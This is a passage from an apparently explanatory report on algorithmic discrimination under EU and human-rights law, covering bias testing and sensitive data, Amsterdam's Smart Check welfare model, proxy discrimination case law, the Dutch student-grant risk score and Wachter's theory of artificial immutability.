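All these calculations assume that the auditor is allowed to know who belongs to which group. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, generally prohibits organisations from processing data about ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, health, sex life and sexual orientation, as well as genetic data and some biometric data. Sex, age, nationality, language and wealth are not on that list.

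The law therefore makes it hardest to test for bias on several grounds where discrimination is most serious. Estimating the information instead of asking for it doesn't avoid the restriction, because the EU Court of Justice held in 2022 that Article 9 also covers data from which someone can deduce a person's sexual orientation. One exception is explicit consent, but consent has to be free, and people who depend on a benefits office may not feel free to refuse. Another exception covers processing that a law permits for reasons of substantial public interest.

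Article 10(5) of the EU's 2024 AI Act created such a permission. It let developers of high-risk systems use sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It did not cover organisations that only used a system, so a benefits office that had bought its software could not rely on the permission.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced Article 10(5) with Article 4a. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to *Rewriting the rules of AI* by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The permission now also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, as well as developers and users of other AI systems and models. The preamble gives the example of software that scores applications for public permits or licences.

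The conditions are strict. An organisation must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job. It must protect the sensitive data with measures such as pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes, and control and document who has access. It must also record why it needed the data. Two further conditions could get in the way of good testing:

- **No access for other parties.** This protects the people in the data, but it seems to prevent an office from handing the data to an independent auditor. The auditor would have to send the office a test to run and trust the results.
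- **Deletion once the bias has been corrected.** A model's behaviour can change when its users change, so an office that deletes the data after one successful correction may have to collect them again to check whether the correction lasted.

Article 4a permits testing but does not require it. Developers of high-risk systems will have a separate duty to examine their data for bias, but the same regulation postponed that duty to 2 December 2027 for uses such as welfare and credit. Until then, the AI Act does not require an organisation to find out whether its software disadvantages a religious minority.

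Privacy and rights organisations mostly worry about the permission itself. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper with groups including Amnesty International, warns that the permission could make sensitive data a normal part of building AI systems. The paper points out that systems outside the high-risk category escape most of the Act's supervision, so regulators may not notice misuse, and that AI tools can increasingly identify people in pseudonymised data. According to the National Law Review, the EU's data protection authorities asked in January 2026 that the processing remain strictly necessary and that its scope be clearly limited. The final text keeps the words "strictly necessary".

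The Dutch tax authority kept records of second nationalities that it did not need, which shows that the fear of misuse is realistic. A separate body, such as a statistics office, could hold the data and return only totals. This would reduce the danger and still allow the test, but it is not clear that Article 4a allows an authority to share its data even with such a body.

Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that on 21 October 2026 EU governments agreed their position on a separate reform of data law that would make it easier to train AI on personal data. EDRi fears that the reform would let developers leave sensitive data in their training sets whenever the data were too difficult to remove. That would be a much looser rule than Article 4a, because the data would no longer have to be used to benefit the people they describe.

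### Testing by equality bodies

A permission for developers and users does little for an equality body, the national institution that handles discrimination complaints, if that body cannot get access to the system. The Council of Europe's non-binding *Recommendation CM/Rec(2026)1* (2026), which its member governments adopted on 4 March, asks states only to consider giving such bodies the right to obtain information about AI systems and to test them. It also encourages states to review their rules on collecting equality data, meaning statistics on how different groups fare, and to start developing standards for discrimination audits. Its list of grounds is longer than that of Article 14 and includes nationality, gender identity, disability, marital status and migrant or refugee status.

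The Council of Europe followed it with a practical tool in September 2026, the *European assessment methodology on algorithmic discrimination* by Louise Hooper, Ylja Remmits and Ioanna Papageorgiou. *How can we detect AI systems contributing to discrimination?* (Council of Europe, 2026) describes it as a step-by-step guide. A caseworker first identifies which algorithmic systems played a part in a case, then gathers the information needed to spot possible discrimination, assesses it both legally and technically, and looks for remedies. Equality bodies from Belgium, Finland and Portugal helped develop the methodology, and the Council of Europe's *New tool to tackle algorithmic discrimination* reports that seminar participants tried out a draft in workshops.

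When an audit starts from a complaint, the person who complained has already suggested a ground and a comparison, so the caseworker does not have to search 128 combinations for a gap. However, people complain only if they know that software was involved.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Smart Check was the city of Amsterdam's model for deciding which welfare applications needed a closer look. The city had more control over the system than any equality body would, and it took fairness seriously from the start. An investigator handling a flagged application could ask for bank statements, summon the applicant to a meeting or visit their home. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find more of the applications it ought to reject, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups.

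Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* is the fullest account of what happened. The journalists received the code and documents, but privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so the city ran the journalists' tests itself and returned the totals. Lighthouse Reports acknowledges that this required some trust and that the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results.

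The model used 15 features, such as income, assets and housing, and none of them stated an applicant's sex, nationality or ethnic origin. The totals divided applicants in eight ways: by sex, age (with cut-offs at 30, 40 and 50), Dutch citizenship, Western citizenship, full-time parenthood and part-time parenthood. They did not cover religion, disability or any combination of characteristics, so they cannot show how the model treated, for example, mothers without Dutch citizenship. Citizenship was only a rough proxy for ethnic origin, as in the childcare benefits case.

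The results for the first model depended on the measure:

| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 33.3% | 39.6% |

Non-Dutch applicants fare worse on the first three measures, and Dutch applicants fare worse on the last. The results differ because the city's own investigators had judged that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in these data needed an investigation, compared with 47% of the Dutch applicants. The city admitted that these judgments were partly subjective, so the gap between the two rates may itself reflect bias.

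The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of mistaken investigations evenly. That aim was sensible, but the measure understates how unequal the risk was for innocent applicants. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants were 1.3 times as likely as Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged. Among applicants who needed no investigation, they were 1.7 times as likely (third row).

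The city then tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, with no consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one. Human caseworkers wrongly investigated women more often than men, but non-Dutch applicants slightly less often than Dutch ones. The software had therefore introduced a bias against migrants that the existing process did not show.

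To correct this, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applicants who had needed an investigation, they gave more weight to Western nationals and less to non-Western ones, and they did the reverse among applicants who had not. The gap by nationality almost disappeared, but the developers had not tried to correct any other gap, and the one between parents and other applicants grew. Lighthouse Reports calls such trade-offs between measures and groups unavoidable. They are unavoidable when the aim is to make several measures exactly equal across groups that differ in the share of people who need an investigation, but a poor model can sometimes improve on more than one measure at once.

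In the summer of 2023 the city used the corrected model on real applications, and the bias reversed. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also led to more investigations, which were hardly more likely to find a problem than those caseworkers had chosen. The threshold for a flag was probably too low, because more than half of the training cases had needed an investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people on welfare. That would explain the extra investigations but not the reversal, which nobody has fully explained. The pilot lasted only a few months, so chance may have contributed.

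The city abandoned Smart Check in November 2023. According to an investigation republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, Paul de Koning, who worked on the project for the city, saw it as progress towards a fairer and more transparent welfare system. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate, thought it endangered welfare recipients' rights in a way that no technical adjustment could fix. The pilot supports de Zwart's doubts about the adjustment, since the correction failed with new applicants. De Koning could reply that the city discovered the failure only because it had tested for it, and that the city had never measured its caseworkers' bias so closely before.

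The pilot could not show whether the software or the staff was fairer, because the model had replaced the caseworkers' first check and there was nothing to compare it with. The Smart Check entry on the *Researchworthiness* page of the Dutch government's Algorithm Register marks the system as out of use. Two years after the pilot, the entry still listed more equal treatment of almost all groups among the system's advantages.

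## Proxies and indirect discrimination

Amsterdam's Smart Check had no field for nationality or ethnic origin, yet its first version flagged non-Dutch applicants far more often than Dutch ones. It did use features such as income and housing, which can differ between the two groups. A feature that carries information about a protected ground without recording it directly is called a proxy. Much of the law on discriminatory software concerns proxies, because a program can usually sort people by ethnic origin without a field for it.

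### Why deleting the column does not prevent this

In the imaginary benefits office, 20% of the 10,000 recipients were born abroad. Suppose that 2,000 recipients have an irregular income, for example because they work on short contracts, and that half of these were born abroad. Learning that a recipient has an irregular income then raises the probability that they were born abroad from 20% to 50%.

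Several features together predict a foreign birthplace much better than one does. Irregular income is four times as common among recipients born abroad (50%, compared with 12.5% of the others), which raises the odds of a foreign birthplace from 1:4 to 1:1. If a recent change of address is three times as common among them, sending money abroad is five times as common, and the three features are independent within each group, the odds for someone with all three are 15:1, a probability of 94%. A model that adds risk points for each feature will treat these people much as if it had a birthplace column.

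Developers sometimes choose such features because of assumptions about who commits fraud. A model can also learn them from biased records. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2023) describes a recruitment tool that Amazon developed but says it never used. The tool marked down CVs that mentioned a women's chess team or a women's college, because Amazon had mostly hired men for technical jobs. The hardest case is a feature that does predict the relevant outcome but also correlates with a protected ground. For example, people with irregular incomes may well make more mistakes on their benefit forms, wherever they were born.

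*Algorithmic discrimination in Europe* (Gerards and Xenidis, 2021) concludes that removing protected characteristics from the data is not enough to prevent discrimination, because learning algorithms can detect proxies for them. Removing the proxies too would leave little usable data, since most facts about a person's job, home and family correlate with some protected ground. An office that removes a protected characteristic from its data can also no longer easily measure the gap between groups.

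### Direct, indirect and by association

A proxy can be so closely tied to a ground that lawyers treat the two as the same. In *Dekker* (1990), a Dutch training centre refused to hire a woman because she was pregnant. The EU Court of Justice held that this was direct sex discrimination, because only women can become pregnant. The British House of Lords reasoned similarly in *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), about a swimming pool that was free for people of state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. Mr James and his wife were both 61, but only he had to pay.

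Few of the features in a risk score are that closely tied to a ground, and the EU Court has not said how close the link must be. In *Jyske Finans*, which concerned a Danish borrower born in Bosnia, it did not consider country of birth inseparable from ethnic origin. Weerts and colleagues show that whether the link is close enough for direct discrimination can depend on whom the judges compare. When an employer bans all visible religious symbols, many religious employees are unaffected, so comparing religious with non-religious staff suggests indirect discrimination at most. But if the judges compare people whose faith requires visible clothing with everyone else, the ban disadvantages only the first group, which looks like direct discrimination. The Court has treated such bans as potentially indirect discrimination, an approach criticised by Eleanor Sharpston, a former Advocate General of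 the Court, among others.

Indirect discrimination covers criteria that are more loosely linked to a protected ground. In *Kalliri* (2017), Greece required all applicants to its police academy to be at least 1.70 metres tall. The rule did not mention sex, but it excluded far more women than men, so Greece had to justify it.

The third route, discrimination by association, protects people who suffer because of somebody else's characteristic. In *CHEZ* (2015), an electricity company in the Bulgarian town of Dupnitsa had put the meters in a mainly Roma district on poles six or seven metres high, where customers could not read them. Elsewhere it placed them at about 1.70 metres. The company said it wanted to prevent tampering. Anelia Nikolova, who ran a shop in the district and was not Roma, complained, and the EU Court held that the race equality directive protected her too.

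*CHEZ* also shows how a proxy can lead a court to find direct discrimination. The Court left the final decision to the Bulgarian judges but pointed them to several facts. The company used high meters only in Roma districts, had suggested that Roma were responsible for most of the tampering, and had produced no evidence of this, saying that the problem was common knowledge. If ethnic stereotypes lay behind the policy, it was direct discrimination, even though the rule concerned a district. The same argument would apply to a benefits office that chose irregular income as a criterion because its managers distrusted migrants. The 1,000 recipients with irregular incomes who were born in the country might then also be able to complain.

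Under the EU equality directives, the available justifications depend on whether discrimination is classified as direct or indirect. Direct discrimination is lawful only under exceptions listed in the legislation, such as for a job that genuinely requires a particular characteristic, although the rules on age are looser. An organisation can justify indirect discrimination with any legitimate aim, provided that its means are appropriate and necessary. It can therefore defend its model by arguing that the model is accurate, and Weerts and colleagues cite a scholar who expects most machine-learning systems to be justified on that basis. Gerards and Xenidis worry that judges who cannot see how a model works will classify its effects as indirect by default, which would allow organisations to use these wider justifications.

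Under the ECHR, it matters less whether a case is classified as direct or indirect discrimination, because the same open test of justification applies to both. The main exception is ethnic origin. A difference in treatment based decisively on ethnic origin can never be justified, but a neutral rule that mostly affects an ethnic minority can be, at least in principle.

The UN Human Rights Committee also uses a single test. In *Althammer v. Austria* (2003), retired employees of a social insurance board complained that the board had abolished a household allowance and raised the allowance for children. They argued that the change mostly hurt pensioners, because few of them still had children of the right age. The Committee accepted that a neutral rule can breach Article 26 without any intent to discriminate, if it affects people of a particular status "exclusively or disproportionately". The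 pensioners lost because the change also hurt current employees without children, and the pensioners had not shown that it affected pensioners disproportionately.

The Committee repeated this principle in *Derksen v. the Netherlands* (2004). A Dutch reform had extended benefits for bereaved children to children whose parents had never married, but only if the parent died after the law took effect. Cecilia Derksen's partner had died the year before, so their daughter received nothing, although she would have qualified if her parents had been married. The Committee found that the daughter had suffered discrimination. On its face, the rule distinguished between children by the date of the parent's death, but that date mattered only for children of unmarried parents.

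### Proof and the missing threshold

A claimant must first produce enough evidence for a court to presume discrimination, after which the burden of proof shifts to the other side. In *D.H.*, the Czech schools case, the applicants relied on statistics based on information from head teachers in Ostrava. These showed that 50.3% of Roma pupils attended special schools, compared with 1.8% of other pupils, which made a Roma child about 28 times as likely to attend one. The government objected that these were subjective estimates and that no official figures existed.

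The Grand Chamber accepted that the figures might not be entirely reliable, but reports by international bodies showed the same pattern. It held that statistics can be enough to shift the burden of proof if they appear reliable and significant on critical examination. It declined to examine the 18 children's cases individually, reasoning that because the system disadvantaged Roma as a group, the applicants had necessarily suffered the same treatment. This reasoning makes indirect discrimination much easier to prove from a log of scores than direct discrimination, for which the Court in *Seydi* wanted evidence about each police check.

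Neither the Strasbourg Court nor the EU Court has set a minimum statistical gap for indirect discrimination. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), British employees could claim compensation for unfair dismissal only after two years in the job. The EU Court noted that 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met this condition, and thought the difference did not appear considerable. Women were 11% less likely than men to qualify, but 38% more likely to go without protection (31.1% of women against 22.6% of men).

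The benefits office could make its disparity look smaller in the same way. It investigates 15% of recipients born abroad and 5% of the others, a threefold difference. But it could instead report the shares it does not investigate, which are 85% and 95%. The first figure is 89% of the second, almost exactly the ratio in *Seymour-Smith*. A fixed threshold would therefore settle little unless the law also specified which outcome to count.

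Weerts and colleagues find signs that inequality in society matters more than a particular number. In *YS v NK*, a case about cuts to large Austrian pensions, Advocate General Juliane Kokott reasoned that the cuts affected more men than women only because men had earned more. She would have required less justification for the cuts because they did not worsen an existing inequality. On that reasoning, a gap that harms migrants should need a stronger justification than an equal gap that harms people born in the country.

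Claimants do not always need statistics to establish a presumption of discrimination. In 2022 a student in Amsterdam complained that face-detection software for online exams often failed to recognise her, apparently because of her dark skin. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights presumed discrimination on the basis of her experience and research on similar software. The university then had to rebut the presumption, and in 2023 the Institute accepted its evidence that the software had not worked worse for her. Shifting the burden of proof does not decide the case, but it forces the party that has the data to produce them.

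### Secret systems and the right to an explanation

Many people never reach that stage, because they cannot see how the system treated anyone else. Mezei and Träger, in *The Digital Equality Turn in the EU*, call this an "enforcement choke point". EU law offers some help. In *Danfoss* (1989), the EU Court held that if nobody can understand an employer's pay system and women earn less on average, the employer must prove that the system does not discriminate. In *Meister* (2012), it held that a rejected job applicant had no right to see the successful candidate's file, but that judges may hold it against an employer if it refuses to give any information.

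The delivery company Deliveroo lost a case in Italy because it did not explain to the court how its software worked in practice. The software ranked riders partly by whether they turned up for booked shifts, and riders with lower rankings had less choice of future shifts. The ranking made no allowance for absences due to strikes or illness. In December 2020, the Court of Bologna found that it discriminated.

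Data protection law gives individuals a more direct way to find out. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check had rated her a poor risk. Citing trade secrecy, the credit agency told her little except that it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally. According to Xenidis, the score it disclosed even suggested that her credit was very good.

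The EU Court held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to her data. She had to be able to understand which of her data the agency had used and how, so a complex formula was not enough. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be sufficient. If the agency claimed a trade secret, it had to show the information to a court or regulator, which would weigh the competing interests.

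In the benefits office, such an explanation might read: "With a steady income, your score would have been below the threshold." The recipient would learn about the proxy, but not that half the people it affects were born abroad. Learning that would require figures for the whole group, which this right does not provide. The right also applies only to solely automated decisions. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the EU Court interpreted this condition broadly, so that a credit score can itself count as the decision if a bank relies on it heavily. An office whose inspectors really choose cases themselves could still fall outside the rule.

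The European Court of Human Rights has said much less about automated systems. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), police used facial recognition to identify and arrest a man who had held a peaceful solo protest on the Moscow metro. The Court found violations of his rights to private life and freedom of expression, but the case was not about discrimination. Its reasoning on evidence could still help in a discrimination case. Russian law did not require the police to record their use of facial recognition, and the Court took into account that this made it hard for him to prove they had used it.

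*Glukhin* is the only Strasbourg judgment in Xenidis's December 2025 survey of case law on algorithmic discrimination. Two notable Article 14 judgments followed in 2026, but *D.A. and R.A.* concerned a benefit cap and *Petrov* concerned a prison caste system. The EU Court may rule on discrimination by a risk score before the Strasbourg court does, because the organisations challenging the French family benefits score have asked the Conseil d'État to refer questions to it.

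### How much of the gap the income rule explains

Suppose a court orders the benefits office to explain why it investigates recipients born abroad three times as often as the others. The office replies that the cause is irregular income, and produces these figures:

| | Born abroad | Born in the country |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular income: investigated | 250 of 1,000 (25%) | 250 of 1,000 (25%) |
| Steady income: investigated | 50 of 1,000 (5%) | 150 of 7,000 (2.1%) |
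| **All recipients: investigated** | 300 of 2,000 (15%) | 400 of 8,000 (5%) |

At the comparison group's overall rate of 5%, the office would have investigated 100 of the 2,000 recipients born abroad, 200 fewer than it did. At the comparison group's rate for each type of income, it would have investigated 250 people with irregular incomes and about 21 with steady ones, or about 271. The different mix of incomes therefore accounts for about 171 of the 200 extra investigations. The other 29 or so arise because, among people with steady incomes, those born abroad are more than twice as likely to be investigated.

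The split depends partly on the method. If the calculation instead uses the rates for recipients born abroad, the income mix accounts for 150 of the extra investigations and 50 remain. Either way, the income rule explains most of the gap.

Researchers call this kind of comparison conditional, because it compares only people who share a characteristic that might justify a difference. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed a version for EU law, conditional demographic disparity. The first step is to subtract a group's share of the people not selected from its share of those selected. Recipients born abroad make up 42.9% of the people investigated and 18.3% of the rest, a disparity of 24.6 percentage points. The disparity is zero among people with irregular incomes and 12.8 points among those with steady incomes. The conditional demographic disparity is the average of these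 two figures, weighted by the number of recipients in each group, which is 10.3 points.

The income rule could still be unlawful despite the lower figure, because the calculation assumes that irregular income is an acceptable reason, which is for a court to decide. The office would have to show that the rule helps it find fraud and that no less discriminatory method would work as well.

The office would struggle to justify using irregular income in this example, which assumes that 5% of recipients in each group commit fraud. If irregular income raised the risk equally in both groups, recipients born abroad would commit more fraud overall, because far more of them have irregular incomes. They don't, so either irregular income doesn't predict fraud or its relationship to fraud differs between the groups. The office might argue instead that irregular incomes cause honest mistakes, but it could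 correct many of those with monthly wage data from employers, without an investigation.

In *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws*, Koutsoviti Koumeri, Legast and colleagues (2023) trained models on three standard datasets and applied both conditional and unconditional fairness measures. The same method of reducing bias performed differently on each dataset. They concluded that a system's legality depends on the case and its justification.

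Weerts and colleagues warn against treating the law as a decision tree, with main rules, exceptions and a verdict at the end of each branch. Judges interpret open-ended concepts in context, so no value of a fairness measure can guarantee that a system is legal. For example, the office could reduce its unconditional disparity to zero by investigating 15% of each group. It would then investigate 1,200 people born in the country instead of 400, without improving anything for people born abroad. The EU Court rejected a comparable solution for workplace benefits in *Cresco* (2019). Austrian law gave members of certain churches a paid holiday on Good Friday, and the Court held that until the law changed, employers had to offer the same benefit to other workers rather than take it away from those who had it.

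### The Dutch student grants

All these questions arose in the Netherlands over a grant for students who live away from their parents, which is about €200 a month more than the grant for those who live at home (DutchNews.nl, 2024). Some students claimed the higher grant while still living with their parents. From 2012 to 2023, DUO, the agency that pays the grants, used a risk score to help decide whose homes to visit. According to Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection* (2024), a change in the law had also made it easier for DUO to establish abuse and had let it fine students as well as reclaim the money.

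DUO calculated the score, which ran from 0 to 180, using fixed rules and no machine learning. The score rose if a student was in vocational education, was young or lived close to their parents. DUO treated 60 points or more as high risk. Its staff then worked through the lists by hand, starting with the highest scores. They considered, for example, whether a student lived with relatives and how much floor space each resident had. Their instructions excluded student houses from visits.

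None of these criteria mentioned ethnic origin. Lawyers gave the first sign of a problem when they told journalists that 367 of the 376 students they had represented had a migration background. People who hire a lawyer are not a random sample, and DUO had no data on origin, so it asked the national statistics office to link its files to records of where students and their parents were born. The office returned only totals, rounded to the nearest ten, and published nothing on groups of fewer than ten people. This let DUO test its system without learning any individual's background. The method counted students whose grandparents had migrated as Dutch, so it could not measure any bias against them as a group.

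Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) analysed these totals for DUO. The table compares students with a non-European migration background to students of Dutch origin in 2014, when 248,650 students received the grant.

| Stage | How many times as likely |
|---|---|
| High-risk score | 2.0 |
| Selected for a check | 6.2 |
| Selected for a check, among students with a high-risk score | 5.5 |
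| Home visit that found no abuse | 3.0 |

Two of the criteria worked as proxies for a non-European background. Students with this background made up 63% of those on the lowest vocational courses but 13% of those at university. They also made up over 40% of students living within a kilometre of their parents, compared with 11% of those living at least 50 kilometres away. They tended to be older, which lowered their scores, but not by enough to cancel out the effects of the other two criteria.

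Manual selection added more to the gap than the score did. Students with a non-European background received 22% of the grants and made up 36% of the high-risk group, but 63% of the students staff selected. The audit found no sign of prejudice by individual officials and pointed to the work instructions as a possible cause. Testing only the software would have been misleading in 2019, when most recipients were vocational students. That year, students with a non-European background were slightly less likely than Dutch students to get a high-risk score, partly because DUO often had no address for their parents and so classed their risk as unknown, but staff still selected them 3.6 times as often as Dutch students.

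A conditional test could have hidden the problem. Two students with the same type of course, age group and distance from their parents always got the same score, so comparing students within such groups would have found no disparity in the scores.

Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, tried to find the disparity without any data on origin. Their program repeatedly splits the students into clusters to find groups whose scores differ, then tests the differences on data it has set aside. It found three clusters, in which 3%, 19% and 50% of students had a high-risk score. Totals from the statistics office, the only data that connected the clusters with migration, suggested that 10%, 17% and 41% of the students in them had a non-European background. An auditor can use the method to decide where to look, but the program sorted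 students by the same three criteria that determined the score, so it was bound to find clusters with high scores.

The audit could not establish whether students with a non-European background abused the grant more often. DUO found more abuse among them, but it had also checked them far more, and its random samples were too small to tell. DUO therefore had little to justify its criteria. According to the legal news service DataGuidance, the Dutch data protection authority found that DUO had based them on "experience and common sense". DUO had also never properly evaluated the system.

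The education minister stopped use of the score in June 2023, after the journalists' reports, and apologised for indirect discrimination in March 2024. That October, a district court annulled a decision against one student because DUO had selected the student with a discriminatory risk profile. In November, the government decided to reverse every fine and repayment demand that resulted from the system.

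In April 2026 the minister went further. In her letter to parliament, *Studiefinanciering* (Ministerie van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap, 2026), she accepted that the state was liable for the harm and acknowledged that the decisions breached the ban on discrimination and data protection law, and that the home visits violated students' privacy. DUO had selected almost 25,000 students. The state plans to offer €500 to about 12,000 who had a visit but no penalty, and €2,000 plus interest to about 10,000 whom DUO penalised, who can instead try to prove a larger loss. The government expects the scheme to cost €80 million, about half of it for administration, and to run until 2030. DUO will handle the claims itself, although some former students doubt that it can be objective.

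The payments will also go to students who did live with their parents, because DUO obtained its evidence against them unlawfully. Vocational students with Dutch parents qualify too, since the payments do not depend on a student's origin. Amnesty International argues that the score discriminated against vocational students because of their social and economic position, regardless of their origin. When Amnesty published its report in 2024, the government had apologised only for the effect on students with a migration background.

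## Groups that no list of grounds names

Software can sort people by thousands of features, most of which are not on any list of protected grounds. DUO's score for student grants treated vocational students badly, and these students were more likely than university students to have a migration background. Without that difference, the score would have treated them just as badly, but a claim of ethnic discrimination would have been much weaker.

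An algorithmic group is a set of people whom a system treats alike because of a pattern in data that need not match any protected ground. *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (Wachter, 2022) includes groups that anyone can understand, such as dog owners, gamblers and video gamers, and groups with no everyday name, such as people who move a computer mouse in a similar way. A program might also group people by familiar features without following a rule that anyone could state, as when it clusters social media users by how often they use certain words.

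Wachter reports that lenders have looked at how fast applicants scroll through a website, whether they use capital letters in a form and whether their Facebook friends have defaulted on loans. Most of these examples come from news reports of the early 2010s, so they show what companies have tried and not how common the practice is now. Custers (2023), in *Reconsidering discrimination grounds in the data economy*, adds the example of the ride company Uber, which noticed that customers with a low phone battery were more likely to accept a higher price. (Uber said that it did not set prices this way.)

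### Harm without a protected ground

Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius imagine an electricity company that studies its unpaid bills. It finds that among customers who drive a certain model of car, live in a certain postcode area and were born between 1981 and 1987, 5% disappear owing an average of €1,000. The company therefore demands a deposit of €1,000 from every new customer in this group, and €100 from everyone else. The group has the same share of women and of each ethnic group as the whole country.

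The prediction may be correct for the group and still wrong for most of its members. Out of every 100 customers who pay the higher deposit, 95 would have paid their bills. The company would hold €100,000 in deposits from these 100 customers against an expected loss of €5,000. Charging each customer €50 would cover the same loss, although reliable customers would never get that money back.

The criteria also seem arbitrary. A customer can see why a company would ask about her income or past debts, but not what her car has to do with her electricity bill. If most people in the group are poor, the deposit also widens inequality, because the people who can least afford it have to pay the most. Similarly, an American online shop charged rural customers more because they had few other shops nearby, while city dwellers, who were richer on average, paid less. In *Equality, AI, algorithms and automated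 decisions*, Gerards (2022) calls such new patterns of systemic disadvantage "emergent discrimination" and notes that EU law does not protect people against them.

Researchers disagree about how often a group has no connection with a protected ground. Wachter thinks that such connections are rare, whereas Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius call their own example of an unconnected group far-fetched. Even that example involves a protected ground, because the birth years make age one of the criteria. Most facts about a person's life probably correlate with some protected ground, but often too weakly to support a legal claim. If 53% of the customers who paid the higher deposit were women, for example, a court would probably not find indirect sex discrimination. Some groups may have only weak correlations with protected grounds, so the gap in protection exists even if complete independence is rare.

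An organisation should not assume that a group is unconnected with protected grounds just because it looks that way. Custers describes how Princeton Review, an American tutoring company, set its online prices by location. Customers with an Asian background were almost twice as likely as others to see a higher price.

### Why the law protects some grounds

Scholars usually give four reasons for treating a ground as suspect: people cannot change the characteristic, it attracts prejudice, the group is vulnerable, and society has excluded the group in the past. None of these explains all the grounds on the lists.

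The law protects only some of the characteristics that people cannot help. It seems unfair to penalise people for such characteristics, and this explains the protection of race well, but a music school may still select students by talent, which nobody chooses. The legal scholar Patrick Shin gives the example of zodiac sign, which is equally impossible to change, and doubts that an employer who used it would be discriminating in the legal sense. The law also protects religion, although people can change their faith. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius explain this by the closeness of belief to conscience and personal identity, which nobody should have to give up to get a job. The law therefore protects some characteristics that people did not choose and some choices that are fundamental to them, but owning a dog or scrolling quickly fits neither description.

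Prejudice explains why judges distrust distinctions based on race or sex, but the law also forbids some accurate generalisations. In *Test-Achats*, the EU Court of Justice stopped insurers from charging men and women different premiums, even though statistics supported the difference. An employer who avoids hiring young women because some will take maternity leave may also be acting rationally, but is still breaking the law. Conversely, many football fans are prejudiced against supporters of a rival club, whom no list protects. The American philosopher Deborah Hellman argues that discrimination is wrong when it demeans people. A bank that marks down fast scrollers does not obviously demean them, because few people have any opinion about fast scrollers.

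The argument from vulnerability is partly about political power. In *Carolene Products* (1938), the US Supreme Court suggested that judges might need to look more closely at laws that burden "discrete and insular minorities", because such groups cannot always protect themselves through ordinary politics. Women are not a minority and do not live apart from men, so this argument cannot be the whole reason for protecting sex. But it may be the best of the four arguments for protecting algorithmic groups. The American legal scholar Bruce Ackerman pointed out in 1985 that scattered, anonymous groups can find it harder to defend themselves than close-knit ones, because their members have trouble organising. Organising is harder still for people whom a bank rejects for their mouse movements, because they don't know that they belong to a group.

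A history of exclusion works as a test for protecting race, religion and disability. It works less well for genetic information, since most people do not know each other's genes, but a 2008 US law bans health insurers and employers from discriminating on that basis. Schools used to force left-handed children to write with their right hands, yet no major treaty lists left-handedness. The legal scholar Iyiola Solanke proposes a more flexible test based on stigma. Her ten questions include whether a label has a long history, whether people use it to stereotype, and whether it blocks access to important resources. Under her test, the law could add groups such as overweight people and drop those that society no longer stigmatises.

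Members of an algorithmic group could answer yes to Solanke's question about blocked resources and no to most of the others. Wachter accepts that dog owners could gain protection if they began to suffer lasting disadvantage in several areas of life. However, many algorithmic groups may not last long enough to qualify, because a system can regroup people whenever it receives new data.

### Artificial immutability

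Wachter therefore concludes that the usual reasons give algorithmic groups little claim to protection, but she still wants discrimination law to cover them. Her argument has four steps:

1. Discrimination law exists so that people can plan their lives and have a fair chance of an education, a job, a loan or a home.
2. Automated systems often decide who gets these things by using criteria that people cannot, in practice, control.
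3. Losing an opportunity because of such a criterion does the same harm as losing it because of an inborn characteristic.
4. The law should therefore treat such criteria as immutable and expect organisations to justify using them.

She derives her account of the law's purpose by comparing theories that emphasise equality, liberty or dignity. Despite their disagreements, most supporters of these theories want the law to secure basic freedoms and access to important goods. She infers that a good criterion should be reasonably stable, open to the people it affects, ethically acceptable, and linked to the decision by evidence or at least by intuition. School grades meet these requirements fairly well, despite biases in marking. Pupils know years in advance that universities will look at their grades, and they can work to improve them.

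A loan applicant might lack such control for several reasons. The bank might not tell her that it records how she scrolls, which Wachter calls opacity. It might tell her only that "online behaviour" counts, without explaining which behaviour is good (vagueness). It might retrain its model so often that whatever helped last year no longer does (instability). Some software analyses eye movements or sweating, which people cannot control and may not know are being measured (involuntariness and invisibility). Finally, the system might group her with other people by a pattern of clicks that has no name, so she could not set out to change it (lack of a social concept).

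Wachter calls the result "artificial immutability". Nothing in the applicant's biology prevents her from scrolling more slowly, but she has no way of knowing that she should. Wachter does not think transparency alone would solve the problem. Someone who learns that an interview program tracks her eyes still cannot control every movement and would not know what an ideal one looked like.

Wachter wants judges and legislators to recognise this lack of control as a harm under discrimination law. She would combine this with a "right to reasonable inferences", which she and Brent Mittelstadt proposed for data protection law in 2019. Before using a system for important decisions, an organisation would have to explain why its data are an acceptable basis for conclusions about people and why those conclusions are relevant to the decision. It would also have to show that its data and methods are accurate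 and statistically reliable. People could challenge unreasonable conclusions afterwards.

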